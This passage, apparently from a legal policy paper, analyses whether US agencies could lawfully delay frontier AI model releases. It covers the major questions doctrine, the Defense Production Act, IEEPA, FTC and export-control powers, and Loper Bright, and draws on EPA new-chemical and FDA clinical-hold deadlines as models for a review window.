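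The justices' views on foreign affairs matter more for AI. Kavanaugh would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, since Congress often means to give the President wide discretion in dealing with other countries. Roberts rejected that exception for the power to impose tariffs, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime, and said little about other powers. Gorsuch allowed that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces.

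If a court accepted an AI order as a foreign-affairs measure, it might not require a clear statement from Congress. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not require one in that field, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not require one in any field. The government would still have to show that the ordinary meaning of the statute authorizes the order, and it lost the tariff case on that question. It would also have to explain why a ban on selling software to Americans is a matter of foreign affairs.

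### Three accounts of the doctrine

Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's power to make law. If Congress has not clearly granted an extraordinary power, the agency loses, even if its reading of the text is strong. He traces the idea to old limits on corporations and agents. In 1786, for example, English judges held that a company of knife-makers could not seize a member's shoddy forks, because Parliament had not expressly given it a power of forfeiture. His practical argument is that once the Court reads a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, the President can veto any bill that would take it back, so Congress needs two-thirds of each house to recover a power it may never have meant to give.

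Barrett treats the doctrine as ordinary reading in context. She gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The words might cover two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel, but most people would not take them that way. If the parent had left tickets to the park on the kitchen counter, most people would think the trip was allowed, even though the parent had never mentioned it. Congress can likewise show what it means without naming every power. Barrett objects to Gorsuch's version because, in her view, a judge who rejects the most natural reading of a statute to discipline Congress has started making policy.

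Gorsuch answers that context alone can't explain the Court's past decisions. In 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although Congress had defined a drug as an article intended to affect the body's structure or function, and nicotine plainly does that.

Kagan sees the major questions doctrine as an unprincipled exception to normal interpretation. In *West Virginia* she wrote that special canons like this one appear as "get-out-of-text-free cards" when the usual method gives a result the majority dislikes. In the tariff case, Gorsuch accused her of applying the doctrine in all but name, since she too relied on the novelty and size of the claimed power. She replied that common sense about how Congress delegates had always been part of her method. Her reply is fair, but it narrows the practical gap between her approach and Barrett's.

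The three accounts lead to different results when the ordinary reading favours the agency but Congress has not explicitly granted the power. Gorsuch would then rule against the agency, Kagan would rule for it, and Barrett would look for further clues. Someone drafting an AI bill does not have to choose between the accounts, because language explicit enough for Gorsuch will satisfy the other two.

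### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 reporting proposal

A general power to delay frontier releases would very probably count as a major question. It would cover every leading developer, no agency has exercised it before, and Congress is still debating whether to create it. The government's best argument is that it could claim a narrower power, because holding one dangerous model for 30 days does not restructure an industry. But the majority in *West Virginia* considered how much power EPA's reading of the statute would give the agency, and a reading that lets an official stop one release on safety grounds would also let him stop later ones.

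The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the first statute an administration might try. Section 101 allows the President to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence, a term that now includes protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could argue that a hosted model is a service and the data centre that runs it is a facility. On that reading, the President could protect the power grid from AI-assisted attacks by allocating both to government testers for 45 days, on condition that nobody else uses the model. The Act delegates very broadly, leaving the conditions and extent of an allocation largely to the President's judgment.

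The reply is that Congress wrote section 101 to get things made and delivered to whoever needs them most, so forbidding anyone to have a product does not count as allocating it. Congress also barred the President from using the section to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to defence. Even if a model counts as a material, it is hardly scarce when its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. This is the better reading, and a judge could adopt it without relying on the major questions doctrine.

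The Biden administration used a different part of the Act for AI, Section 705, which lets the government demand information from companies. Commerce has long used it to survey the industries that supply the military. In September 2024 BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, proposed a rule for companies that planned within six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The rule would have required them to report every quarter and then answer follow-up questions within 30 days, on topics such as safety tests and the security of their model weights.

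There was a decent case for that rule, because section 705 expressly covers information-gathering and officials cannot tell whether the armed forces will have reliable AI without asking the firms that build it. But a company could have argued that Congress had authorised surveys of industrial capacity, not permanent supervision of model safety. No court settled the point. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. Even if it had, the proposal contained no standstill.

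### Emergency powers, consumer protection and export controls

Even after the tariff case, IEEPA looks more promising for the government than one might expect. The statute doesn't mention tariffs, but it contains the words "prevent" and "prohibit", and the majority named blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses. If a foreign intelligence service were trying to acquire a model, the President could declare an emergency and prohibit the transfer under the statute's plain language. Courts rarely second-guess a declaration of emergency.

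The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) limits what the President may prohibit, because it applies only to transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has some interest. If foreign shareholders or customers were enough to bring a developer under the statute, the President could close the domestic business of almost any large American company by declaring an emergency, which is the kind of sweeping claim that worried Chief Justice Roberts. The statute's exclusion for "informational materials" is another obstacle. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. IEEPA could support an order against particular foreign recipients, but it is a poor basis for making Calder, the hypothetical developer with a model to release, wait before selling to Americans.

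The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need a foreign connection to act. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC may also ask a federal judge for an injunction when a company "is about to violate" the law, which could mean before a release. The ban on unfair practices can cover new technology. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC treat a hotel chain's weak data security as an unfair practice, though section 5 does not mention hacking. If Calder were about to sell an assistant that its own tests showed would leak customers' bank passwords, the FTC would have a good case for stopping the sale.

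The FTC can use that power against only one company at a time, with evidence about one product and a judge's agreement. Section 5 does not require Calder to file a notice or wait while the FTC looks for a problem. The wording also fits the gravest risks poorly, since the victims of an engineered pathogen would mostly be people who had never bought the model. The FTC also has no particular expertise in biological weapons. Using the word "unfair" to justify a general standstill would resemble the attempt to require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers under a statute about "safe and healthful working conditions". The Court blocked that rule in 2022.

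The export-control statute is the only one of the four that an administration has used to pull a frontier model from the market, in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. It suits published weights best, because posting weights on a public website makes them available in every country at once, so a licence requirement for foreign transfers would in practice hold up the American release as well. Congress gave the President express power over exports, and several justices would allow him more latitude on national-security matters such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign militaries.

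But BIS's regulations have long left most published software and technology outside export control, and even its January 2025 rule on model weights exempted weights that a developer had published. BIS could change those regulations, but a sudden reversal would invite comparison with EPA's new reading of "system". More fundamentally, export control does not apply to a hosted model that Calder offers only to verified citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. A general power to delay releases would have to cover that case.

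### How much guidance Congress must give

If Congress tried to avoid these arguments by giving an agency every power over AI that the agency might want, the statute would face a constitutional limit, the requirement of an intelligible principle. Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, a statute that delegates authority must set a policy for the agency to pursue and limits on how the agency may pursue it.

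The Court applied this test in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress did not set the amount but required contributions "sufficient" to support the programme, and the challengers argued that this let the FCC tax without limit. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three in an opinion by Justice Kagan. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may raise only what the programme needs. She also found that Congress had specified whom the programme should help and what kinds of service it could fund. The Court let the FCC rely on a private company's calculations because the FCC kept the final say. An AI office that used outside laboratories to test models would want to keep the final say too.

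Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented chiefly because he thought Congress itself had to limit the amount of a tax. The majority's test is easier to satisfy. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only two cases, both in 1935. The statute in one of them, Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan, closely resembles a release ban. Congress had let the President forbid interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits but had given him no policy for deciding when to do so. Kagan also wrote in 2025 that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole national economy. A power over all frontier models might have that effect.

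### Two clauses

Suppose Congress enacted this:

"The Office shall take appropriate action to ensure the responsible release of artificial intelligence."

If the Office relied on this clause to block Calder's model, it would probably lose. "Appropriate action" might include a ban, but it might equally mean publishing guidance or offering voluntary tests, and under *West Virginia* a court should not find a major power in words that merely could include it. Kagan might read the clause more broadly if the rest of the statute showed that Congress expected the Office to stop releases. The clause also provides only a weak intelligible principle, since "responsible" does not identify the harm to prevent or when the Office must allow a release. That weakness alone might not invalidate the clause. In 1943 the Court upheld a power to license broadcasters in the "public interest", although it could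 look to the rest of the statute for guidance. A judge would more likely read the clause narrowly than strike it down, leaving the Office with a power to give advice.

A more careful Congress might write:

"A developer may not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until 45 days after it files notice with the Office. Within those 45 days, the Office may by order prohibit the release for up to 180 days if it finds, from test results, that the model would substantially help a person without specialist training to make a biological or chemical weapon and that the developer's safeguards do not prevent this. If the Office issues no order in that time, the developer may release the model."

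This clause should survive both doctrines. Congress has named the power, so nobody has to infer it. "Suspend" or "delay" would work as well as "prohibit", since Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, who disagreed about tariffs, both denied that the major questions doctrine requires magic words. The clause's policy is to keep weapons out of the hands of people who could not otherwise make them. The computing threshold, the required finding and the time limits restrict the agency's power, much as caps and deadlines do in the tariff statutes that Roberts contrasted with IEEPA.

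The more precise clause covers only biological and chemical weapons, so the Office could not object if it found that Calder's model could shut down a regional power grid. Congress could add "or any other serious risk", but that would bring back much of the vagueness of the first clause. Adding "or carry out a cyberattack likely to cause mass casualties" would broaden the Office's authority while still giving a court something definite to check.

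## Loper Bright and who interprets the statute

Even a statute that clearly lets the Office hold back a model will contain words that Calder and the Office read differently. Suppose Congress forbids a developer to "deploy" a new model during the objection window. Calder lets forty business customers try its model under a testing agreement and says this isn't deployment. Before Loper Bright in 2024, a federal judge who found the word unclear would usually have accepted the Office's reading if it was reasonable. Now the judge has to decide independently what "deploy" means, but will still defer considerably to the Office on what the model can do and how dangerous it is.

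### Chevron and the herring boats

The old rule, Chevron deference, came from a 1984 dispute over air pollution. Congress had required permits for new or modified "stationary sources", and EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then add a polluting boiler without the permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld EPA's reading and set out a two-step test for judges. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed the statute regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

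That rule ended with a dispute over fishing. Congress lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. Congress named three groups that must pay for the observers, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them. In 2020 the Service adopted a regulation that made herring boats pay for some observers anyway, at up to $710 a day. The Service estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by a fifth. Several fishing companies sued. The federal appeals court in Washington found the statute unclear and deferred to the Service, and the federal appeals court in Boston also ruled for the Service.

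In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section also requires deferential review of an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but not of its interpretations of law. Roberts reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning and that ambiguity is often an accident of drafting, so judges should not assume that an ambiguous statute gives the agency power to interpret it.

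Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress knows it will leave gaps in statutes and would rather have experts fill them. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", and she did not know many judges who would feel confident doing that. Roberts answered that judges have always handled technical statutes with the help of the agency's explanation, and that Congress can give the choice to an agency if it wants to. This last point makes the dispute matter much less for a new AI statute, because the drafters know the rule and can delegate such choices expressly. Kagan's objection still applies to the many gaps they will fail to foresee.

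A court can uphold an agency's rule without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. The justices in Loper Bright did not decide whether the herring boats had to pay. In July 2025 a trial judge in Rhode Island read the statute for himself and upheld the rule again.

### What the Office would keep

Congress can still give an agency discretion, and Roberts described several ways to do it. Congress can delegate the definition of a term. Nuclear operators, for example, must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase Congress left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define by regulation. Congress can also let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides independently how far the delegation goes and, within those limits, checks only that the agency reasoned sensibly.

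Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, observe that this restrained review arguably echoes Chevron, the doctrine the Court had just overturned. The important change is that unclear wording no longer qualifies an agency for it, as it did under Chevron, and the judge now has to find that Congress really meant to leave the choice to the agency.

Flexible words therefore help the Office under Loper Bright, though they hurt it under the major questions doctrine. Congress can account for both by explicitly granting the power to stop a release and using "appropriate" only for smaller choices, such as which safeguards Calder has to add before it files again.

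Even where Congress has delegated no interpretive authority, the Office's reading may still persuade the judge. Under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. A definition of "deploy" that the Office published soon after the statute passed, and kept, would carry more weight than one that first appeared in a letter blocking Calder's model. How much weight an agency's view should get is unsettled. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, lists this among the questions the Court has not definitively answered.

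### Law, fact and prediction in one objection

Suppose the Office objects on day 30 and Calder sues. The Office has found that Calder's model would substantially help an untrained person make a pathogen, that the safeguards will not hold, and that the trial with forty customers has already violated the standstill.

The meaning of "deploy" is a question of law. A judge would look at any definition in the statute, the ordinary use of the word and the surrounding provisions. If Congress had separately exempted testing by a developer's own staff, for example, the judge might infer that testing by outsiders counts as deployment. The Office's engineers have no advantage in interpreting the word. The Office has a slightly better claim to deference on whether this particular trial fits the definition, because the answer depends on what the customers could do with the model. In the 1940s the Court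 sometimes deferred to agencies on such mixed questions of law and fact, including whether newsboys were "employees". Roberts called that practice inconsistent, so the Office could not count on it.

Whether the model can help someone build a weapon is a question of fact. Suppose the Office gave twenty untrained people the model and another twenty a search engine, and those with the model planned more of the laboratory steps correctly. Suppose also that Calder's own trial found no difference. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the judge asks whether the Office reasonably relied on its own trial, not which trial is more convincing.

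The leading case on that test is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The federal car-safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives because carmakers would mostly fit automatic belts and drivers would detach them. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency may act on uncertain evidence, but it must address the important parts of the problem and explain how the facts support its choice.

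Calder's best argument would therefore be that the Office overlooked something. The Office might have tested the model with the safeguards off, although Congress had told it to consider whether they worked, or dismissed Calder's trial without giving a reason. The Office would have to answer evidence like Anthropic's in June, that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws.

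This factual question also contains a legal one, because "substantially help" implies a comparison. If the judge decides that Congress meant help beyond what existing AI models provide, a trial comparing the new model with a search engine used the wrong comparison, however well the Office ran it. Congress would help the Office by specifying the comparison in the statute.

Courts defer most to an agency's predictions, such as how likely the harm is and whether the safeguards will hold for a year. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would leak nothing, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption, partly because the Commission had admitted the uncertainty and used cautious estimates elsewhere in its analysis. The Court said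 that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

The Court reasoned similarly in May 2025, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil from Utah's Uinta Basin. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the appeals court in Washington had faulted the Board for impermissibly limiting its study of the environmental effects. All eight justices who took part reversed that decision. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion gave agencies "substantial deference" on what an environmental study should cover and in how much detail. He also kept Loper Bright's distinction, under which judges decide what a statute means but defer to agencies on choices that depend on facts and forecasts.

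The Office could cite both cases, but neither fits perfectly. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that the holding rested on the majority's view of the environmental statute as a procedural check and "not a substantive roadblock". An objection to Calder's model is a substantive roadblock. In both cases, the agency wanted a project to go ahead and the Court refused to let environmental review stop it. The formal test is the same when an agency stops something, but a judge may well read the agency's explanation more closely when it is the only thing keeping a finished product off the market. Deference also assumes that the agency has expertise, so the Office would have trouble invoking Baltimore Gas if it had copied its forecast from a contractor's slides.

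### Changing the test while an application is pending

AI testing methods change every few months, so the Office will be working out its standards while developers' notices are pending. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in a case about flavoured vaping liquids.

Since 2009 Congress has barred companies from selling a new tobacco product until the FDA authorizes it, which requires the company to show that the sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. Its staff told manufacturers in 2018 that they would not have to submit any specific kind of study, and in 2019 that the agency would not require long-term studies. More than 500 companies had applied to sell some 6.5 million products by a court's deadline of September 2020. In July 2021, an internal FDA memo treated the lack of a randomized trial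 or a study following users over time as a "fatal flaw". The FDA later replaced that memo and said it had not relied on it. But in August and September 2021 it refused applications for over a million flavoured products, mostly because they lacked strong evidence that the flavours had benefits over tobacco-flavoured versions. In October 2021 it published its final rule on what an application must contain.

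Two of the companies won in the full appeals court in New Orleans, which thought the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Alito wrote that an agency may change its position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons and considers people who seriously relied on the old position. But a company first has to show that the agency had taken a position. Alito described the FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance", and its guidance was so noncommittal that the refusals did not contradict it.

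The FDA had no such excuse for how it treated marketing plans, which set out how a company would keep its products away from children. It had called the plans critical, then left them unread for the sake of efficiency. The agency did not ask the justices to approve of that, and they sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether the mistake had made any difference.

The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) considered the FDA's approach "neither new nor surprising", but the decision is worrying for Calder. If the Office announces that it will accept any sound safety test and then objects because Calder did not run a controlled trial with novices, the announcement may not count as a promise that Calder can enforce. The Office is in a stronger position in court if it has said less beforehand. Calder also could not rely on a hint that the Office would concentrate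 on models with published weights. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Alito as saying that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion "is not a ‘serious reliance interest.’"

The decision helps a licensing agency more than it would help an Office running an objection window. The vaping companies had to prove their case, so the FDA could refuse them for lack of evidence. If Congress requires the Office to find, from test results, that a model is dangerous, the Office could not make that finding just because Calder had not provided a trial.

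The justices also left open whether the FDA should have set its standards by a formal rule, with public comment, before deciding individual applications. Agencies can usually choose either method unless Congress has prescribed one, but some judges now scrutinize that choice. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* (2026) quotes Judge McKeague, of the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, warning that the National Labor Relations Board would upset Congress's delegation if it used individual cases to issue general rules. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring the Office to publish its test methods by rule and to evaluate each notice under the version in force on the day it was filed.

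### A model just over the threshold

Suppose the statute covers any model "trained with more than 10^26 operations". Calder used 8 x 10^25 operations in the original training, when the model learned to predict text. It then used 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The original training alone is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 x 10^26 is above it. Calder releases the model without filing a notice, and the Office orders it withdrawn.

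If Congress has not delegated the definition, a judge has to find the best reading of "trained". The Office can argue that reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, that engineers call it training, and that Congress wrote "trained" without limiting it to the first stage. Calder can answer that the industry treats the original run as separate, and that the Office's reading could catch a small firm that modestly improves someone else's large model.

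Calder could also argue, more narrowly, that generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning isn't training, because the model does the same work when it answers a customer. Generating attempts takes much of the computing in reinforcement learning. If it took 2.2 x 10^25 operations and the weight adjustments took only 0.8 x 10^25, leaving out the attempts would reduce the total to 8.8 x 10^25 and put Calder below the threshold again.

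The Office probably has the stronger argument, because the attempts have no purpose except to train the model. But the judge owes the Office's reading no deference. Under Chevron, the Office would very likely have won, since its reading is at least permissible. If Calder wins, the statute does not cover its model and the Office has no case, no matter how dangerous the model is.

A similar dispute over a number reached the federal appeals court in Washington. Federal law favours certain small power plants with a "power production capacity" of no more than 80 megawatts. A Montana project combined 160 megawatts of solar panels with a 50-megawatt battery, but its equipment could send only 80 megawatts to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission counted only what could reach the grid. The court deferred to that reading in 2023, then had to reconsider after Loper Bright. In September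 2025 it upheld the Commission again, this time because it thought the Commission's reading was the best one.

In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. Earlier courts had deferred to the agency both when it classified broadband as a telecommunications service and when it did not. The Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself and held that broadband was not a telecommunications service.

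Suppose Congress had written "trained, as the Office defines that term by regulation, with more than 10^26 operations". If the Office had already issued a rule that counts all computing used to produce the final weights, including the attempts, Calder would probably lose. The judge would ask whether the rule stays within the delegation and whether the Office explained it. Calder could challenge the explanation, but it would not be enough to offer a better definition. The Office still could not lower the threshold to 10^25, because Congress delegated the meaning of "trained" and not the number. Nor could it count the operations a model uses to serve customers after release, which would bring models under the statute because many people use them. And if the Office had issued no regulation before it moved against Calder, it could not supply the definition in its order.

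Overtime law shows how such a clause works. Congress exempted executives and professionals from overtime pay and let the Labor Department define those terms by regulation. In Mayfield v. Department of Labor (2024), the appeals court in New Orleans held that this power allowed the department to set a minimum salary for the exemption, although the statute does not mention salary. Two months later, a trial judge in Texas struck down a steep increase in that minimum because he thought salary had begun to displace job duties, the test Congress had chosen.

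The hard cases fall between those two drafts. Most regulatory statutes contain a general clause letting the agency make rules to carry them out, and judges disagree about whether that clause delegates the meaning of a particular word. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* describes a view generous to agencies, under which an agency that has to apply an imprecise term to particular situations may also draw the necessary lines. That would help the Office decide whether a borderline customer trial is a deployment. It would help less with the threshold, because a judge can work out from the statute's text and structure whether "trained" includes reinforcement learning, and this view leaves such questions to the courts.

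The Sixth Circuit has been stricter. In December 2024 it refused to find a delegation in a deportation law whose standard is "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". Mondaq's *6th Circ. Ruling Paves Path Out of Loper Bright Twilight Zone* describes the ruling as essentially requiring a clear statement from Congress. *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026) discusses a later case in which all three judges accepted a labour regulation because they were bound by a 2007 Supreme Court decision that had upheld it as within a delegation. Judge Bush added that he would otherwise recognize only a delegation that Congress had clearly connected to a specific term or provision. Under his test, a general rulemaking clause would leave courts to decide what "trained" means.

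*Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reported in January that agencies still win most of these cases, according to a Justice Department lawyer. The department defends agencies in court, so it is not a neutral source. A good overall record also offers little assurance to an Office whose whole authority over a model depends on the meaning of one word.

Congress could settle Calder's case with one sentence. California's 2025 frontier AI law has such a sentence, which counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A fixed list gives developers certainty, but it may leave out ways of improving a model that engineers find later. Congress could write the list into the statute and expressly let the Office add to it by regulation, so that covering a new technique would not require a new Act.

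## Deadlines in new-chemical and drug-trial review

Even with clear authority over Calder's model and a definition of "trained" that every judge accepts, the Office could fail to decide on time. Federal agencies have dealt with late decisions for decades in two other fields. A company has to notify EPA 90 days before making a new industrial chemical, and the FDA 30 days before testing a new drug on people. The drug trial may begin if the FDA has not answered by day 30, but the chemical company has to keep waiting if EPA has not answered by day 90. Until Congress changed the rule in 2016, chemical companies could also go ahead if EPA missed its deadline, so the chemicals programme offers something close to a before-and-after test.

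### Ninety days for a new chemical

Congress created the chemical notice in section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). The current version of the section requires EPA to review each notice and make a finding about the chemical's risk to health or the environment. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may start making it immediately, even if the 90 days haven't ended. If EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical as far as necessary, up to a ban.

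Most chemicals fall between those two findings. EPA may lack the information to judge the risk, think that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable one, or expect the company to make enough of it that many people will be exposed. In each case EPA must issue an order. The order can forbid manufacture until the company has done more tests, but it usually allows manufacture on conditions, such as protective equipment for workers. EPA is not allowed to consider the costs of a restriction when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

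Outright refusals are rare. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency closed 2,299 notices between June 2016 and July 2025. It allowed 787 chemicals onto the market without restrictions and 1,016 with them, and blocked 23, some only until the company had done more tests. A federal appeals court later threw out nine of those 23 decisions. Companies withdrew the other 473 notices, some presumably because they expected a refusal.

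The wording of the standard gives EPA a lot of discretion. Under the same statute, EPA cleared two-thirds of the chemicals it finished reviewing in fiscal year 2019 without restrictions, but only one in seven in 2023. A chemist can defend either "not likely to present" or "may present" for the same substance on the same evidence, and that choice determines whether the company gets an unrestricted product or an order.

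### The default rule before and after 2016

Under the original 1976 Act, a company could start manufacturing when the 90 days ran out unless EPA stopped it, which was difficult. If EPA lacked information about a chemical, it could propose an order, but the order did not take effect if the company filed objections within 30 days. EPA then had to ask a federal judge for an injunction, much as the antitrust agencies still do to block a merger.

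EPA made findings on only about 20% of notices under that system. It dropped the other 80% from further review, and those chemicals could go to market. An agency with few toxicologists has good reason to spend their time on the chemicals that worry it, so EPA was not necessarily careless in dropping the rest. But nobody had to sign a finding that a dropped chemical was safe, so an outsider could not easily tell whether EPA had judged it harmless or had run out of time or data.

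In 2016 Congress removed the objection procedure and required EPA to decide on every notice. A company may now start only after EPA has made its finding and taken any action the finding requires. If EPA misses the deadline, it must still make a decision and must refund the fee, which is $37,000 for most companies under the 2024 fee schedule. The refund does little to compensate a company with an idle production line, and EPA can keep the fee if it certifies that the company caused the delay.

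Some of the people who drafted the amendment say they didn't intend a big change. Dimitrios Karakitsos, the lead chemicals staffer on the Senate committee at the time, told a House hearing that Congress had based the language on its understanding of EPA's existing practice, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the text, which requires EPA to make a finding on every chemical, when it had previously made one for only a fifth of them. EPA says its workload rose roughly fivefold as a result.

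### A backlog measured in years

Congress did not provide five times the staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA typically finished less than 10% of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. Officials mainly blamed a shortage of money and specialists, and EPA pointed out that its TSCA appropriations had stayed roughly level for six years after the amendment.

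On 1 July 2025, EPA had 436 notices under review. It had closed 216 in fiscal year 2024, so at that pace it would need two years to close them all, even if nobody filed another. For about a third of the notices, though, EPA was waiting for 59 companies to send information and for 86 to sign an order.

More recent figures come from outside the agency. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 pending notices on 28 May 2026, of which 416 were more than 90 days old and 307 more than a year old. The council lobbies for chemical makers and wants the law changed, but its total is close to EPA's figure from the year before. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the whole backlog, which appears to include exemption applications, at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January but above EPA's comparable total of 540 in July 2025.

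Congress tried to limit how far EPA could extend the deadline. EPA may extend a review for good cause by up to 90 days in total, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge the extension in court. As of GAO's 2023 report, EPA had used this power once since 2016, after a government shutdown. Instead, EPA gets the applicant's permission to take longer, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes.

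EPA's reviewers are under pressure to ask companies to suspend the review period, because Congress requires them to issue any order at least 45 days before the period ends. On a plain reading, that leaves them half of the 90 days to study the chemical. A company has little reason to refuse. It can't start manufacturing without a finding, even after the deadline passes, and a hurried reviewer may well decide that the information is insufficient and issue a restrictive order. Once the company agrees to the suspension, the review is no longer legally late and EPA owes no refund. The deadline therefore does little to speed up a review, even though both sides have complied with it.

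Congress set the 90 days to begin when EPA receives the notice. In practice, EPA starts counting only after it checks that the notice is complete, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). EPA had found 157 notices invalid or incomplete by July 2025.

GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers. Sixteen reported delays, eleven said the review process had damaged relations with customers, and ten said it had hurt them financially. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check the firms' accounts of their losses. But six of the firms said that slow review of new chemicals protects the old ones already on sale, and this point also applies to AI. If Calder has built a model with better safeguards than its predecessor, a six-month delay keeps people using the older one.

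Congress considered changing the law in 2026. A House draft published in January would have let EPA restrict a chemical as a possible risk only if harm was more likely than not, and would have ended EPA's duty to issue an order whenever it found such a risk. It would also have required the Administrator to explain each late review personally and given companies less freedom to suspend the review period, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). Senate Republicans published their own draft, and a Senate committee held a hearing on it in March. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemical safety office under Biden, said at the hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year and that the agency could not carry out changes without more resources (National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation,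 Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026)). She also opposed dropping the requirement that EPA review a chemical before it reaches the market, as The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* reported.

Neither draft made much progress. In September Congress put off the amendments and extended EPA's authority to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After the November elections, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees again but would probably not change the law's substance (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

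### Thirty days for a drug trial

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to people, it sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. The application contains laboratory and animal test results, details of how the company makes the drug, and the trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the FDA agrees. To stop the trial, the FDA has to impose a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way.

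Congress allows a hold if the drug represents an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial, taking into account the trial's design, the investigators' qualifications and how ill the participants already are. It also lets the FDA add other grounds by regulation. The FDA lists them in 21 CFR 312.42. For phase 1, the first and smallest trials, the main grounds are:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
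- The investigators are not qualified to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.

The FDA may also impose a hold on some trials for life-threatening diseases if they exclude men or women because the drug might harm their ability to have healthy children. It may hold the larger phase 2 and phase 3 trials if the plan is clearly too badly designed to answer the trial's question.

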